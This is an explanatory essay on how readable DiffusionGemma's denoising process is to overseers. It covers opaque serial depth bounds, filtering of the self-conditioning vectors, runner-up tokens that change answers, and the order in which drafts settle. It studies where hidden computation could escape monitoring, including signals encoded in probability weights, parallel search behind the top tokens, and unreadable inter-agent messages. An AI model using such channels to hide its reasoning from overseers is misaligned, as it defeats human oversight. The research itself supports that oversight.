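Engels and colleagues applied a calculator that Brown-Cohen's team had released to DiffusionGemma and its autoregressive sibling, both with a context of 256,000 tokens.

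| Model | States treated as readable | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Every written token | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Everything passed between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Only the prompt and finished blocks | 608,016 | 28.6 |

If the states between denoising steps are readable, the longest unreadable path runs through a single step. Its depth grows in proportion to L · (log N + log D + log C), where C is the number of positions on the canvas. The log C term is included because those positions also attend to one another.

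If the states aren't readable, the path can continue. The last layer of one step determines the self-conditioning vectors, the first layer of the next step takes them in, and so on until the block is finished. With T steps in a row, the depth becomes proportional to

T · L · (log N + log D + log C)

Readable tokens on the canvas don't shorten this path, because the path can bypass them through the vectors or any other unreadable channel.

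The figure of 608,016 assumes that the model uses all 48 steps, but it is only about 26 times the figure for one step. If every step after the first adds the same amount, the two published bounds imply

depth(T) = 23,571 + 12,435 · (T − 1)

The first step is probably deeper because its longest path includes reading the prompt. Most blocks take 12 to 16 steps, for which the formula gives much lower values:

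| Denoising steps | Depth if the states between steps are unreadable | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 160,356 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 210,096 | 9.9 |
| 48 | 608,016 | 28.6 |

This agrees with Engels and colleagues' estimate that the usual depth may be about a third of the worst case. The worst case still matters for oversight. The sampler stops early when the model's predictions settle, so the blocks that use the most steps may be the ones where the model has the most to work out.

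A longer chain of thought doesn't increase any of these figures, because the vectors don't carry over from one block to the next. In this respect DiffusionGemma differs from proposed models that reason entirely in hidden states, whose opaque depth grows with the length of the reasoning.

DiffusionGemma also does less serial computation in total than Gemma 4. To write 256 tokens, Gemma 4 makes 256 passes in a row, with a readable token after each, while DiffusionGemma makes at most 48. The worry is that DiffusionGemma's computation, though shorter, may pass through fewer readable states.

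### What the count gets wrong

The calculator tends to overestimate depth. Its figures for four Gemma 3 models were about 28% higher than those Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out by hand. This error would cancel out in a ratio of two models' depths if it affected both equally.

One error probably doesn't cancel out in the DiffusionGemma comparison. Both models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few specialised subnetworks. To run faster, the software sorts the tokens by subnetwork and later restores their order. The sorting adds nothing to the model's reasoning, but the calculator counts it as depth, as Engels and colleagues explain. That may be why the depth bound is higher for Gemma 4 26B A4B than for Gemma 4 31B (13,750), which doesn't use such subnetworks.

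The calculation for Gemma 4 includes a sort over the whole context. After the first step, DiffusionGemma should only need to sort its 256 canvas positions, so the error should inflate the later steps less. Without the sorting, the worst-case ratio would then be closer to 48 than to 28.6, as the formula with the factor T also suggests.

Redwood Research found a similar distortion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoregressive model that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. This rescaling adds about 12,200 to the model's depth, although it uses no learned parameters and could hardly contain a plan. Redwood calls this a flaw in the definition of depth.

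Depth also doesn't measure how much a model does in parallel. Testing 200 possible passwords in parallel takes only about eight more levels than testing one, and those extra levels are for picking out the password that worked. A denoising step processes 256 positions at once, whereas Gemma 4 processes one new position per pass when it writes. DiffusionGemma may therefore have more room for a broad search between two readable states, even if they are only one step apart. Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation between readable states, mainly out of concern that groups of AI agents exchanging unreadable messages could do a huge amount of hidden work in parallel.

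Developers can also increase the depth of each step. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a masked model that runs its middle layers several times within a step before it commits any tokens. Its drafts would look like those of any other masked model, so an overseer would need to know the architecture to tell how much computation happens between one draft and the next.

Low depth also doesn't guarantee that there are intermediate drafts to read. Lafa's one-step blocks have only the depth of a single pass, but they leave no such drafts.

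### Whether diffusion models can use the depth

An upper bound limits what a model could hide. It isn't evidence that the model hides anything, or even that it can use its many steps effectively. Theoretical results on how useful the steps are appear to conflict, mostly because they rest on different assumptions.

*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2025) proves that a masked model can carry out any circuit of depth d in d denoising steps, given a long enough canvas. In the paper's construction, each step computes one layer of the circuit and writes the results onto the canvas, where the next step reads them. The number of steps an autoregressive model would need grows with the total number of gates. The intermediate results do appear in the drafts, but as strings of two symbols that a person could copy without understanding.

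The size of the canvas a model needs depends on whether it can change tokens it has already committed. If it can't, every intermediate result stays in the finished text, so the canvas has to hold the whole circuit. If it can remask or revise tokens, it can reuse their positions and needs far less space. But reusing positions also erases the model's working from the final text, which makes oversight harder.

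In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) studied how the number of steps must grow with the size of the problem. To track how something changes through a list of updates, a masked model needs a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the list's length, while a chain of thought needs a number that grows with the length itself. For other problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, writing in parallel probably doesn't reduce the number of steps in this way. A masked model can still solve them by imitating an ordinary chain of thought, but it needs a larger canvas.

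They also proved that a masked model with a fixed number of steps is in the same complexity class as a single pass. DiffusionGemma isn't a masked model, but its steps are also capped, at 48 per block. But such results apply to problems whose size grows without limit. On a problem of fixed size, 48 passes may well achieve much more than one.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, make a stronger claim: diffusion models can't solve inherently serial problems even with unlimited steps. Their proof relies on how quickly the denoising process converges. After T steps, the gap between what the model generates and what it was trained to generate is at most proportional to

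(size of the output) / T

A fixed number of steps is therefore enough to reach a given accuracy on an output of fixed size, however large the problem is. A fixed number of shallow passes is still a shallow computation, so any further steps only refine the answer.

The theorem applies when the output has a fixed size, as when a model denoises a single answer with no room for working. It also assumes that the network has learned the standard denoising objective well. The broader claim depends on the unproved belief that shallow circuits can't solve some problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A text diffusion model that writes out its reasoning along with the answer produces more text for harder problems, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

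Svete and Sabharwal found a related limit for masked models that uncover positions at random and predict every masked token perfectly. Such a model can predict the answer directly from the question, so it does not need the extra steps. Practical samplers avoid this limit by committing the most confident predictions first, which lets a model solve the easy parts of a problem and build on them.

Text diffusion models can therefore reason serially in principle, but DiffusionGemma may not be very good at it within a block. It does much better on AIME when the same weights are run from left to right. This could be because the model makes little use of the depth available to it, or because tokens committed in the same step clash.

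### Which states count as readable

The choice between 1.1 and 28.6 depends on whether the intermediate states count as readable, which opaque serial depth doesn't measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone. The other is to examine how the model was trained. Developers usually train a diffusion model on one denoising step at a time and reward it for recovering human text, so nothing pushes the drafts to become a private code for later steps. Training through several steps at once would weaken this argument. By the same reasoning, Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept blends of tokens as readable when training hasn't given the blends another purpose.

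Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood, use a stricter rule in their version of the measure, NLS depth. (The letters stand for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated.) For a state to count as readable, it must meet three conditions:

- The model must have learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code.
- The state may contain only tokens whose meanings come from that training.
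- Developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data.

They add that training must not adjust the state as if it were one more hidden layer.

Redwood Research classifies LLaDA and Dream as low-depth under this rule because they pass on only tokens and masks. DiffusionGemma counts as high-depth because it passes on an average of several tokens' vectors, which is not itself a token. During pretraining, a token in the text meant that this word came next, but an average has no such established meaning. The soft-masked models would presumably count as high-depth for the same reason, even though an overseer can record everything they pass on.

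The rule can also be too lenient. It counts a chain of thought as readable even if it became garbled during training. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure that developers can calculate before training a model, using only its design and training plan.

Their circuits differ too. A gate can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a context of S tokens, they get approximately

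L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. More powerful gates make for shallower circuits. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research arrives at 1,954, while Brown-Cohen's team got 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with the calculator. Only figures from the same method can be compared. The finding by Sheffield and colleagues that no open model with a chain of thought exceeds 17,000 therefore doesn't contradict the 21,235 for Gemma 4.

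Redwood Research suspects that text diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, even if they pass on only tokens, because they write so much at once and their intermediate text may look garbled. It considers an alternative definition that would limit how much text a model may produce per pass. A sentence at a time would be fine, but 10,000 tokens would not, and DiffusionGemma's 256-token canvas is somewhere in between.

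Engels and colleagues test readability and, based on their experiments, favour the figure of 1.1, though they call the argument "not airtight". Redwood considers such work worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expects it to become less effective as models grow.

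## Whether the vectors passed between steps can be read as words

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is close to Gemma 4's only if people can read everything that passes between its denoising steps. The tokens on the canvas are easy to read, but the self-conditioning matrix S, which has 256 rows of about 2,800 numbers each, is not.

Engels and colleagues use the term "variable transparency" for how well people can read single snapshots of the model's state, such as the vectors passed between steps.

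### Turning vectors back into words

The experiments build on the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. A language model normally produces word scores only after its last layer, where it compares the final vector with the embedding of every token. The logit lens makes the same comparison with a vector from somewhere else in the network:

score of token v = x · embedding(v)

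Here x is the vector, and the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the results. The highest-scoring tokens are roughly what the model would have written if it had stopped at that point.

Most hidden vectors can be only partly translated into words, because a vector can also hold things that don't correspond to any word. The rows of S are easier to read because the sampler builds them from word probabilities. An overseer can log those probabilities before the sampler blends them, rather than working backwards from the vector.

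Each row is hard to read because it comes from 262,144 probabilities, nearly all of them tiny. Two positions could have the same leading word and still differ in thousands of small probabilities, and in principle a model could learn to use those differences as a signal that no reader would notice. Engels and colleagues asked how many of these probabilities the model needs. If it performs just as well when the next step receives only a few likely tokens, its performance doesn't depend on anything hidden in the rest.

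This test covers only the vectors passed from one step to the next. Engels and colleagues had trouble getting the logit lens to work well on the intermediate layers, and they list explaining why as an open problem.

### Cutting the blend down to a few tokens

They tried two filters. One keeps the k most likely tokens at each position, and the other keeps every token whose probability is at least p. (They call the second filter "top p", but p is a minimum probability, so a smaller p lets more tokens through.) The filter ran at every position in every step and changed only the self-conditioning vectors.

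The discarded probability has to go somewhere, because the total must stay at 1. Scaling up the surviving tokens would make the model look more confident than it was. Engels and colleagues instead spread the leftover probability evenly over all the discarded tokens, by giving each of them the same logit:

c = ln( (sum of e^logit over the discarded tokens) / (number of discarded tokens) )

The sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary doesn't change, so every surviving token keeps exactly the probability it had before.

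Suppose that at the last position of the pens example the model gives 70% to 14, 25% to 12 and 2% to 13, with the last 3% scattered thinly over everything else. A cutoff of p = 0.03 keeps 14 and 12. The other 262,142 tokens share the remaining 5%, which comes to about 0.00002% each, and the row of S becomes

0.70 · embedding(14) + 0.25 · embedding(12) + 0.05 · (average of all the other embeddings)

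That last average is practically the same vector whichever tokens the filter discards, so nothing passed to the next step indicates that 13 was ever a candidate. If no token at a position reaches the cutoff, the whole row becomes an average of the vocabulary, which indicates only that no token clearly stood out there.

The model never encountered such flat leftovers in training, so some of the harm from filtering could come from unfamiliar input rather than lost information. Engels and colleagues note that their method may overestimate the effect, which makes a finding of no harm more convincing.

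They tested the filtered model, with thinking switched on, on programming problems from Natural2Code and LiveCodeBench, variants of competition problems from the AMC, AIME and IMO, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Scores tended to improve as the filter let more tokens through, and matched the unmodified model's at k = 8 and at p = 0.03.

Eight tokens take up at most 8 × 18 = 144 bits, and their eight 16-bit weights add another 128. This cuts the total for 256 positions to about 70,000 bits, less than a hundredth of the 11.5 million that S can hold. That is still 15 times the capacity of the canvas, and almost half of it is in the weights, which aren't words. A model could in principle encode information in the difference between a weight of 0.60 and one of 0.61. There is no sign that DiffusionGemma does this, and rounding the weights before the next step would be a simple way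 to check.

It makes sense that the model can do without most of the blend. Google describes self-conditioning as a memory of the model's earlier predictions and its confidence in them. Gao suggests that the network uses this memory to judge how far to trust a token and to spot random filler on the canvas. The leading candidate and its probability would usually be enough for both purposes.

### Which tokens survive the filter

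A short list of tokens is readable only if the tokens make sense. To find out what the tokens were, Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The model wrote up to four blocks per prompt, with early stopping switched off so that every block went through all 48 steps. At each position and step, the researchers compared the tokens that passed the filter with the model's final text.

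Each token went into the first category it fitted. The examples in the table are invented and refer to the last position of the pens sum, where the final token is 14. The actual categories of 12 and the minus sign would depend on the embeddings.

| Category | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | It ends up at this position | 14 |
| Adjacent token | It ends up within 10 positions of this one | = |
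| Similar to final | It is one of the 50 nearest neighbours, by embedding, of the token that ends up here | 12 |
| Similar to adjacent | It is similar in this way to a token that ends up nearby | − |
| Other | None of the above | zebra |

With the cutoff at p = 0.03, more than 85% of the tokens fell into one of the first four categories even in the earliest steps. Most were the final token, or close to it or to a neighbour. The early steps are more informative than the later ones because a block typically settles within 12 to 16 steps. By step 40 of a run that can't stop early, nearly everything will match the final text simply because the text has stopped changing.

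The top-8 filter left far more tokens unexplained, especially late in the run. Once the model gives one token 99.9% of the probability, the filter still passes on seven more, which are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues say these extra tokens are probably noise, but they can't rule out hidden reasoning in them. The cutoff drops these tokens and the benchmark scores still hold up, so the case for readability rests on the cutoff result rather than the top-8 result.

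The categories cover at most 1,071 tokens, because a token can match the final token or one of its 50 neighbours at any of 21 positions. That is 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a token drawn at random would almost never count as explained. But a comma or the word "the" appears within ten positions of almost any point in a text, so it can match regardless of its role in the model's state. Comparing the surviving tokens with the final text of an unrelated prompt would show how many matches come from common words alone.

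The argument also combines evidence from different kinds of task. The filter left scores intact on hard mathematics, science and programming, but the classified tokens came from everyday chat. If the model does any unusual work between steps, it is more likely to do so on a competition problem than on a request for an email, so the classification would be worth repeating on harder problems.

The categories count a token as explained when it resembles the final text, so the tokens that best pass the test are the least informative to an overseer. A token that revealed an abandoned plan would probably be classed as "Other". In a summary of the study, Engels, McDougall and colleagues put the share of early tokens that match nothing at about 10%. They say some of these may be readable, either as guesses at a different wording or as intermediate results that the model is using. They would like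 someone to examine the cases where the model is confident in a token that resembles nothing in the final text.

### One token per position

A second team repeated the experiment with harsher cuts, down to a single token at each position. Accuracy fell with the default sampler. The team read the outputs and found that the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. That looked more like a breakdown than the loss of a piece of reasoning, so the team tried gentler sampler settings.

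| Setting | Default | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature | 0.8 falling to 0.4 | 1.0 falling to 0.5 |
| Entropy limit for keeping tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The lower entropy limit makes the sampler keep far fewer tokens. In the earlier example with entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.9, the default limit kept four tokens, and the new one would keep two. With these settings, most of the loops disappeared, and the model largely kept its accuracy with one token per position. The team concluded that the earlier loss was mostly an artefact of the sampler, because truncation had put the model in a situation it hadn't been trained for.

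The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* offers some independent support by describing the same failure in a model whose vectors were intact. After the first stage of training, DiffusionGemma performed poorly when limited to 48 steps. On GPQA questions, it began with sound reasoning and then fell into repetition. The entropy also collapsed, which the sampler treated as a sign of confidence, so it stopped early. More steps helped, up to 192, and the second stage of training, which combined reinforcement learning with practice at using fewer steps, eliminated the loops. The model was therefore already prone to looping when limited to few steps, and filtering its vectors may simply have made the looping return.

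Another possible explanation is that the runners-up in the vectors help DiffusionGemma coordinate many uncertain positions at once when it has only a dozen steps, and slower sampling might make up for their loss. A sampler that keeps fewer tokens per step and takes more steps relies more on the canvas. The model writes down a few tokens it is sure of, reads them back and continues, much as an autoregressive model does. If so, the runners-up do matter at normal speed, although readable tokens can also carry whatever they contribute. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and changing the three settings one at a time would help.

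The result is good news for an overseer in either case. If the model can solve most problems when the next step receives little more than the top token at each position, a log of predicted drafts contains most of the information the model needs to solve them.

### When a runner-up changes the answer

The same team went looking for exceptions, meaning tasks in which the model computes with tokens that aren't its top choice. It found two.

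In the letter-shift task, the model must pick a capital letter between A and W, write it, and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. DiffusionGemma does this reliably. In a typical run, it writes G and J.

The researchers paused such a run partway through and added some probability to a different letter at the first position, but not enough to displace G as the top choice. In one case they added H, and one step later the second letter had changed from J to K, three places after H. Over many runs, adding a letter mostly raised the probability of the letter three places after it and lowered that of J.

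The model calculated the K correctly from a letter that the predicted draft didn't show. Someone reading only the top tokens would have seen a G followed by a K and taken the K for a mistake.

The model could also handle several such letters at once. When the researchers added more than one runner-up at the first position, the matching letters at the second position all rose together more often than chance would predict. People worry about this kind of parallel computation in models that reason in vectors, because a model that runs one calculation on many candidates at once could search broadly while its top tokens showed a single line of thought.

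But the calculation may be a special case. The researchers suggest that the network could represent the alphabet as points on a circle, so that moving three letters along means rotating by 3/26 of a full turn, or about 42 degrees. Rotation is a linear operation, and a linear operation T treats a blend as the sum of its parts:

T(0.6 · G + 0.4 · H) = 0.6 · T(G) + 0.4 · T(H) = 0.6 · J + 0.4 · K

A network that can rotate one letter can therefore also rotate a blend of letters. Tripling an angle doesn't have this property, and when the researchers asked for multiplication by three instead of a shift, the runners-up had no significant effect. Taking an absolute value didn't work either. The researchers couldn't easily find this kind of parallel computation in other settings. Most steps in a proof or a plan are nothing like a rotation, so this mechanism wouldn't help a model much with them.

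The letter experiment is also limited because the researchers inserted the runner-up themselves. It shows that the model responds to such a token, but not whether the model ever uses one on its own.

The second task was to write a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words come in the same order forwards and backwards. For the first few steps the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." Then it changed to "All for one and one for all" and stayed that way. Only the second sentence is a palindrome, so the model had corrected itself.

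The winning phrase started with almost no probability and gained more at each step while the other sentence still occupied the canvas. This rise alone would prove little, because even a plain masked model can repeat a guess with growing confidence without carrying it over between steps. The researchers therefore deleted the phrase's probability from a certain step onwards. The takeover could then fail to happen, and the model stayed with the leaves, which shows that the phrase's growing probability was part of what caused the change.

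A filter that seems harmless on average can still matter in a case like this one. A phrase that starts with a probability near zero spends its first steps below any cutoff, including p = 0.03. Under that filter, the model would have had to raise the phrase above 3% without the vectors carrying it between steps, and it might or might not have succeeded. Passing on only the top token would have kept the phrase out of the vectors for as long as another candidate was more likely.

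It also shows that an overseer should save the leading few candidates and their probabilities, not just the top tokens. That record would have let the overseer watch, in ordinary English words, as the second sentence became more likely relative to the first, whereas the top tokens alone would have shown only an abrupt replacement.

### How far to trust the reading

Both exceptions show that the model can use the information in its vectors, which is evidence against the idea that the runners-up have no effect. They are also the best evidence that the words in the vectors mean what they appear to mean. Adding H to the blend had the effect that an H should have, and counting matching tokens could not have shown this. In the letter task, at least, the average behaved like a set of letters, each with its usual place in the alphabet, although Redwood Research classes these vectors as unreadable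 because pretraining does not give an average of tokens a fixed meaning.

Another objection is that decoded words may describe a state without driving the computation. One looped language model runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Its developers can decode text after every loop and consider that text a faithful snapshot, but they treat it as a readout of the hidden state, not as the mechanism. In such a model, the full hidden state goes on to the next loop, including anything the decoded words leave out.

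This objection is weaker against DiffusionGemma, whose vectors are computed only from the word probabilities. A complete log of those probabilities therefore leaves nothing out, but a shortened one does. The weakest part of the case is the argument for shortening the log, because it depends on average benchmark scores. If a model gets 73% on a test of 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a filter that ruined one question in a hundred would be impossible to spot. Overseers worry most about rare behaviour, and none of these benchmarks gives a model any reason to conceal what it is doing. Engels and colleagues ask whether the filter fails on particular problems, and what those problems look like. The letter and palindrome tasks are a start, but they are small puzzles that researchers found by searching for them, and nobody knows how common such cases are in ordinary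 use.

Familiar words may also stand for something unfamiliar. A written chain of thought can already mislead, and Engels and colleagues warn that calling a translated vector "interpretable" carries an even higher risk of making deceptive or opaque reasoning seem harmless. In the pens example, a 12 in the blend would probably count as similar to the final 14, and so as explained, whether or not it came from a real calculation.

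The *Technical Report* omits these reservations. It cites the study by Engels and colleagues and says that the vectors map "robustly" to readable tokens, "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency". But the filter experiments concern variable transparency, the weaker property. On algorithmic transparency, Engels and colleagues still think DiffusionGemma is harder to follow than a comparable autoregressive model, because any token on the canvas can influence any other, and readable snapshots don't show which tokens influenced which.

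## Whether the sequence of drafts shows how the answer was reached

An overseer who can read every draft still has to work out why one draft turned into the next. Engels and colleagues use the term "algorithmic transparency" for how far the drafts make this possible.

In an autoregressive model, the order of the text partly shows how the answer was reached, because later tokens can't have influenced earlier ones. For example, a conclusion at position 200 can't have influenced a premise at position 50. We also know the exact state the model was in when it wrote each token, as Engels, McDougall and colleagues point out in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*. Within a DiffusionGemma canvas, all positions can influence one another, so the order of the text doesn't rule out influence in either direction.

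The drafts restore some of this information, since a later draft can't influence an earlier one. In the pens example, 14 first appears in the second predicted draft, when the canvas holds only a bracket, a plus and an equals sign. In a plain masked model, the written 3, 4 and 2 therefore can't have produced the 14, even though the finished line reads like a calculation that ends in it. The same drafts from DiffusionGemma would not support that conclusion, because the self-conditioning vectors would have carried the first step's guesses at those digits into the second step.

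The model generates blocks in strict order, so the difficulty arises only within each 256-token block. A block can still hold a short argument from start to finish.

### Length and structure come early

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, the model's word predictions were still uncertain, but it gave nearly 100% probability to padding, the filler that follows the end of a text, at every position beyond 55. The finished answer was 50 tokens long.

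If p_i is the probability of padding at position i, then 1 − p_i is the probability that the text uses that position. Adding these up gives the expected length:

E[L] = Σ (1 − p_i)

On a canvas of five positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 2.6 tokens. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate from the first step closely tracked the final length, and two steps later it was almost exact.

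This is one of the few cases in which we can infer something firm about cause from the drafts alone. During the first step the canvas holds only random tokens and the vectors are all zero, so the estimate must come from the prompt. Other diffusion models make similar estimates. In *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware*, Rossi, Cirò and colleagues (2026) cut the canvas to an estimated length before generation began. They found no statistically significant loss on any of four benchmarks, and a gain on two. For LLaDA, *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that recomputing the estimate at later steps, up to the tenth, changed it by less than 10 tokens on average.

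It's less clear whether the early length estimate makes the model fit its explanation into about 50 tokens or is just a by-product of the model having learned what two-sentence answers look like. One test would be to force the padding to start at position 30 and see whether the explanation gets shorter.

Code also appears out of order. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a Python function that finds the longest contiguous subarray in a list of integers. The model first wrote the function name and the code block markers, then the main loop, and then the tracking variables and comments that come earlier in the function. Engels and colleagues saw this skeleton-first pattern across many code prompts. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025) describes a similar "sketch-first" pattern in another diffusion model, which wrote from left to right on other tasks.

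A comment above a loop reads like a plan for the loop, but if the comment settled after the loop did, the model may have written it to describe code that already existed. Someone reviewing the code can't tell from the finished function which settled first.

But the drafts don't prove it, because the loop may have been easier to predict than the comment. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied LLaDA2-flash, a masked model with 100 billion parameters. The tokens it most often settled together were newlines, punctuation, the delimiters of structured data and stock phrases. A model can fill these in early without having planned anything around them.

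### A corrected count

In another run, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. An autoregressive model can't go back and change a number it has already written. By step 4, DiffusionGemma's top prediction was 9, with moderate confidence. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence.

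In the drafts, 8 became the leading answer only as the model filled in the reasoning, so the reasoning could have produced it. Someone who saw only the final text, where the answer comes before the justification, might suspect that the justification had not influenced the answer.

The change from 9 to 8 doesn't show whether the model replaced a bad guess with a calculated number or counted correctly both times and changed its reading of the question. The squares from 400 to 800 run from 20² to 28², so there are nine, or eight if you leave out 400 itself. Engels and colleagues treat 9 as a wrong answer, but it is the right count if "between" includes the endpoints.

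The model sometimes settles on an early answer and the words around it before the reasoning is done, and doesn't correct itself later. This is common when a different answer would shift the rest of the text by one position. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model may need to stay uncertain about the answer until it finishes the reasoning.

### One word in several places, two texts at once

DiffusionGemma sometimes predicts a word before the word's position is fixed. When Engels and colleagues asked it for a function that classifies sequences of brackets, the word "bracket" had substantial probability at many neighbouring positions in the function's description before settling into its final places. They call this token smearing. It did not occur when the model had to continue a Collatz sequence, in which each number depends on the one before and the model can't predict far ahead.

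Smearing therefore gives an overseer a hint about which parts of a text the model can predict without working through what comes before them. It doesn't show how many times the smeared word is likely to appear in the final text. Suppose "bracket" has a probability of 50% at each of two neighbouring positions. The model may be certain to use the word exactly once, at one position or the other, or it may be equally likely to produce a phrase that uses the word twice and one that doesn't use it at all. The expected number of uses is 1 in both cases, and the logged probabilities are identical.

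The squares run also contains a larger version of the same effect, which Engels and colleagues call sequence smearing. DiffusionGemma uses one token per digit (the pens example simplified this), so a two-digit answer moves everything after it one position to the right. At step 3, the model's predictions were a roughly equal mixture of a text with a one-digit answer and a text with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. An invented sentence shows what this looks like:

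| Version | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 9 | squares | lie | between |
| Two digits | 1 | 2 | squares | lie |

The log contains two candidates for each position. Only two of the 16 possible combinations form sensible text. Here a reader can easily pick them out because both use the same words, but it would be much harder with two different plans, each spread over a hundred positions. Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, which keeps several partial texts going and later chooses among them, and find it somewhat concerning.

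So far the researchers have seen the model do this only to sort out spacing, and have found no convincing example with two quite different meanings. The palindrome experiment comes closer, since two different sentences were candidates for the same canvas. An overseer could separate such alternatives by restarting the model many times from the same intermediate state and reading the complete texts that result.

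### Measuring the commit order

Engels and colleagues picked out individual runs, and they list the frequency of these behaviours as an open question. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured the order in which DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts tokens. They assembled 686 prompts of six kinds, from school mathematics to JSON, a rigid format for structured data. Their main run used 20 prompts of each kind with five random seeds per prompt, for 600 generations. For each position, they recorded the first call to the sampler that accepted a token there.

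They summarised the order with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares tokens two at a time. A pair is concordant if the token on the left settled first, and discordant if the token on the right did. Some pairs are ties, because the sampler accepted both tokens in the same call. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and N pairs in total, the version that adjusts for ties is

τ_b = (C − D) / √(N · (N − ties))

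The value is 1 if the model writes one token at a time strictly from left to right, and −1 if it does so strictly from right to left. A value near 0 means that a token's position does little to predict when it is written.

The nine tokens of the pens example form 36 pairs. Each of the three steps committed three tokens, so nine pairs are tied. Of the other 27 pairs, 19 settled from left to right and 8 from right to left, so τ_b is 11 / √(36 · 27), or about 0.35.

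| Task | τ_b | Tokens per call | Pairs that tie | Untied pairs that settled left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% | about 80% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% | about 80% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% | about 84% |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% | about 83% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% | about 77% |
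| JSON | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% | about 46% |

The first three columns of numbers come from Asaria and colleagues. The last one follows approximately from their averages, because the share of untied pairs that settled left to right is

½ · (1 + τ_b / √(1 − share of ties))

DiffusionGemma tends to write from left to right on every task except JSON, though about a fifth of the untied pairs on those tasks go the other way. In JSON, most pairs tie, and the rest split almost evenly between the two directions.

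When several tokens settle in the same call, the drafts don't show the order in which they were worked out. The sampler draws these tokens independently, but the network's layers pass information between positions before that, so a calculation at one position may have shaped the prediction at another. No draft exists between the two, so an overseer can't tell which position influenced the other. At 25 tokens per call, a whole line of working in a mathematics problem can settle at once.

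Ties also lower the correlation, but most of the shortfall in the mathematics score must come from tokens that settled out of order. Asaria and colleagues calculate that the score would have been 0.96 if the model had written strictly from left to right in runs of 16 tokens. The actual score was 0.51, and they attribute much of the difference to ties. However, a left-to-right run in which 28% of the pairs tie would still score about √0.72, or 0.85.

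The order is clearer on a larger scale. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the positions for mathematics into fours, the correlation between groups was 0.59, and with groups of 64 it was 0.91. Drafts are therefore a better guide to which passage came first than to which word did. The higher correlation isn't evidence of a more orderly process, because it ignores the disorder within the larger groups.

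Padding sits at the end of the canvas and the sampler accepts it early, so counting it gives a misleading correlation of about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards. Asaria and colleagues leave it out. Zhong and colleagues saw a related pattern in LLaDA2-flash, which tends to place the end of the text first and then fill in what comes before it.

The results for DiffusionGemma may not carry over to other models. On mathematics, reasoning and code, Zhong and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 within the blocks of LLaDA2-flash, using a version of the statistic without the adjustment for ties. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reports two other measures, on which an autoregressive model scores 1 and a random order scores 0.5. On programming problems, LLaDA scored 0.93 for broad order but only 0.63 for local order. According to *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026),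 SDAR, which writes in blocks, stays closer to left-to-right order than LLaDA does.

### What the order can establish

An autoregressive model writes from left to right however it reasons, so its writing order gives no information beyond the text itself. A diffusion model's writing order can vary with the task and sometimes seems to follow the logic. In Sudoku, the masked models that Zhong and colleagues tested tended to fill in the easier squares first, as a person would. The letter-shift team gave DiffusionGemma a task that required it to write its reasoning in reverse. The tokens tended to settle in logical order, although the model still had some tendency to write from left to right.

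The sampler chooses which tokens to fill in by how certain the model is of them, so the order only sometimes matches the steps of the reasoning. Filling in an easy Sudoku square helps with the harder ones, but the model may be just as certain of a closing bracket in a program, even when that doesn't help it work anything out.

The order in which the sampler accepts tokens may also make a token's influence appear to start later than it did. In DiffusionGemma, a token can affect others through the vectors before it reaches the canvas, as the winning palindrome did.

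Asaria and colleagues' method can also date an answer too early, because it records only the first acceptance at each position and the sampler may later drop that token. If the sampler accepted the 9 at step 4 of the squares run and the 8 at step 7, the method would date the answer to step 4.

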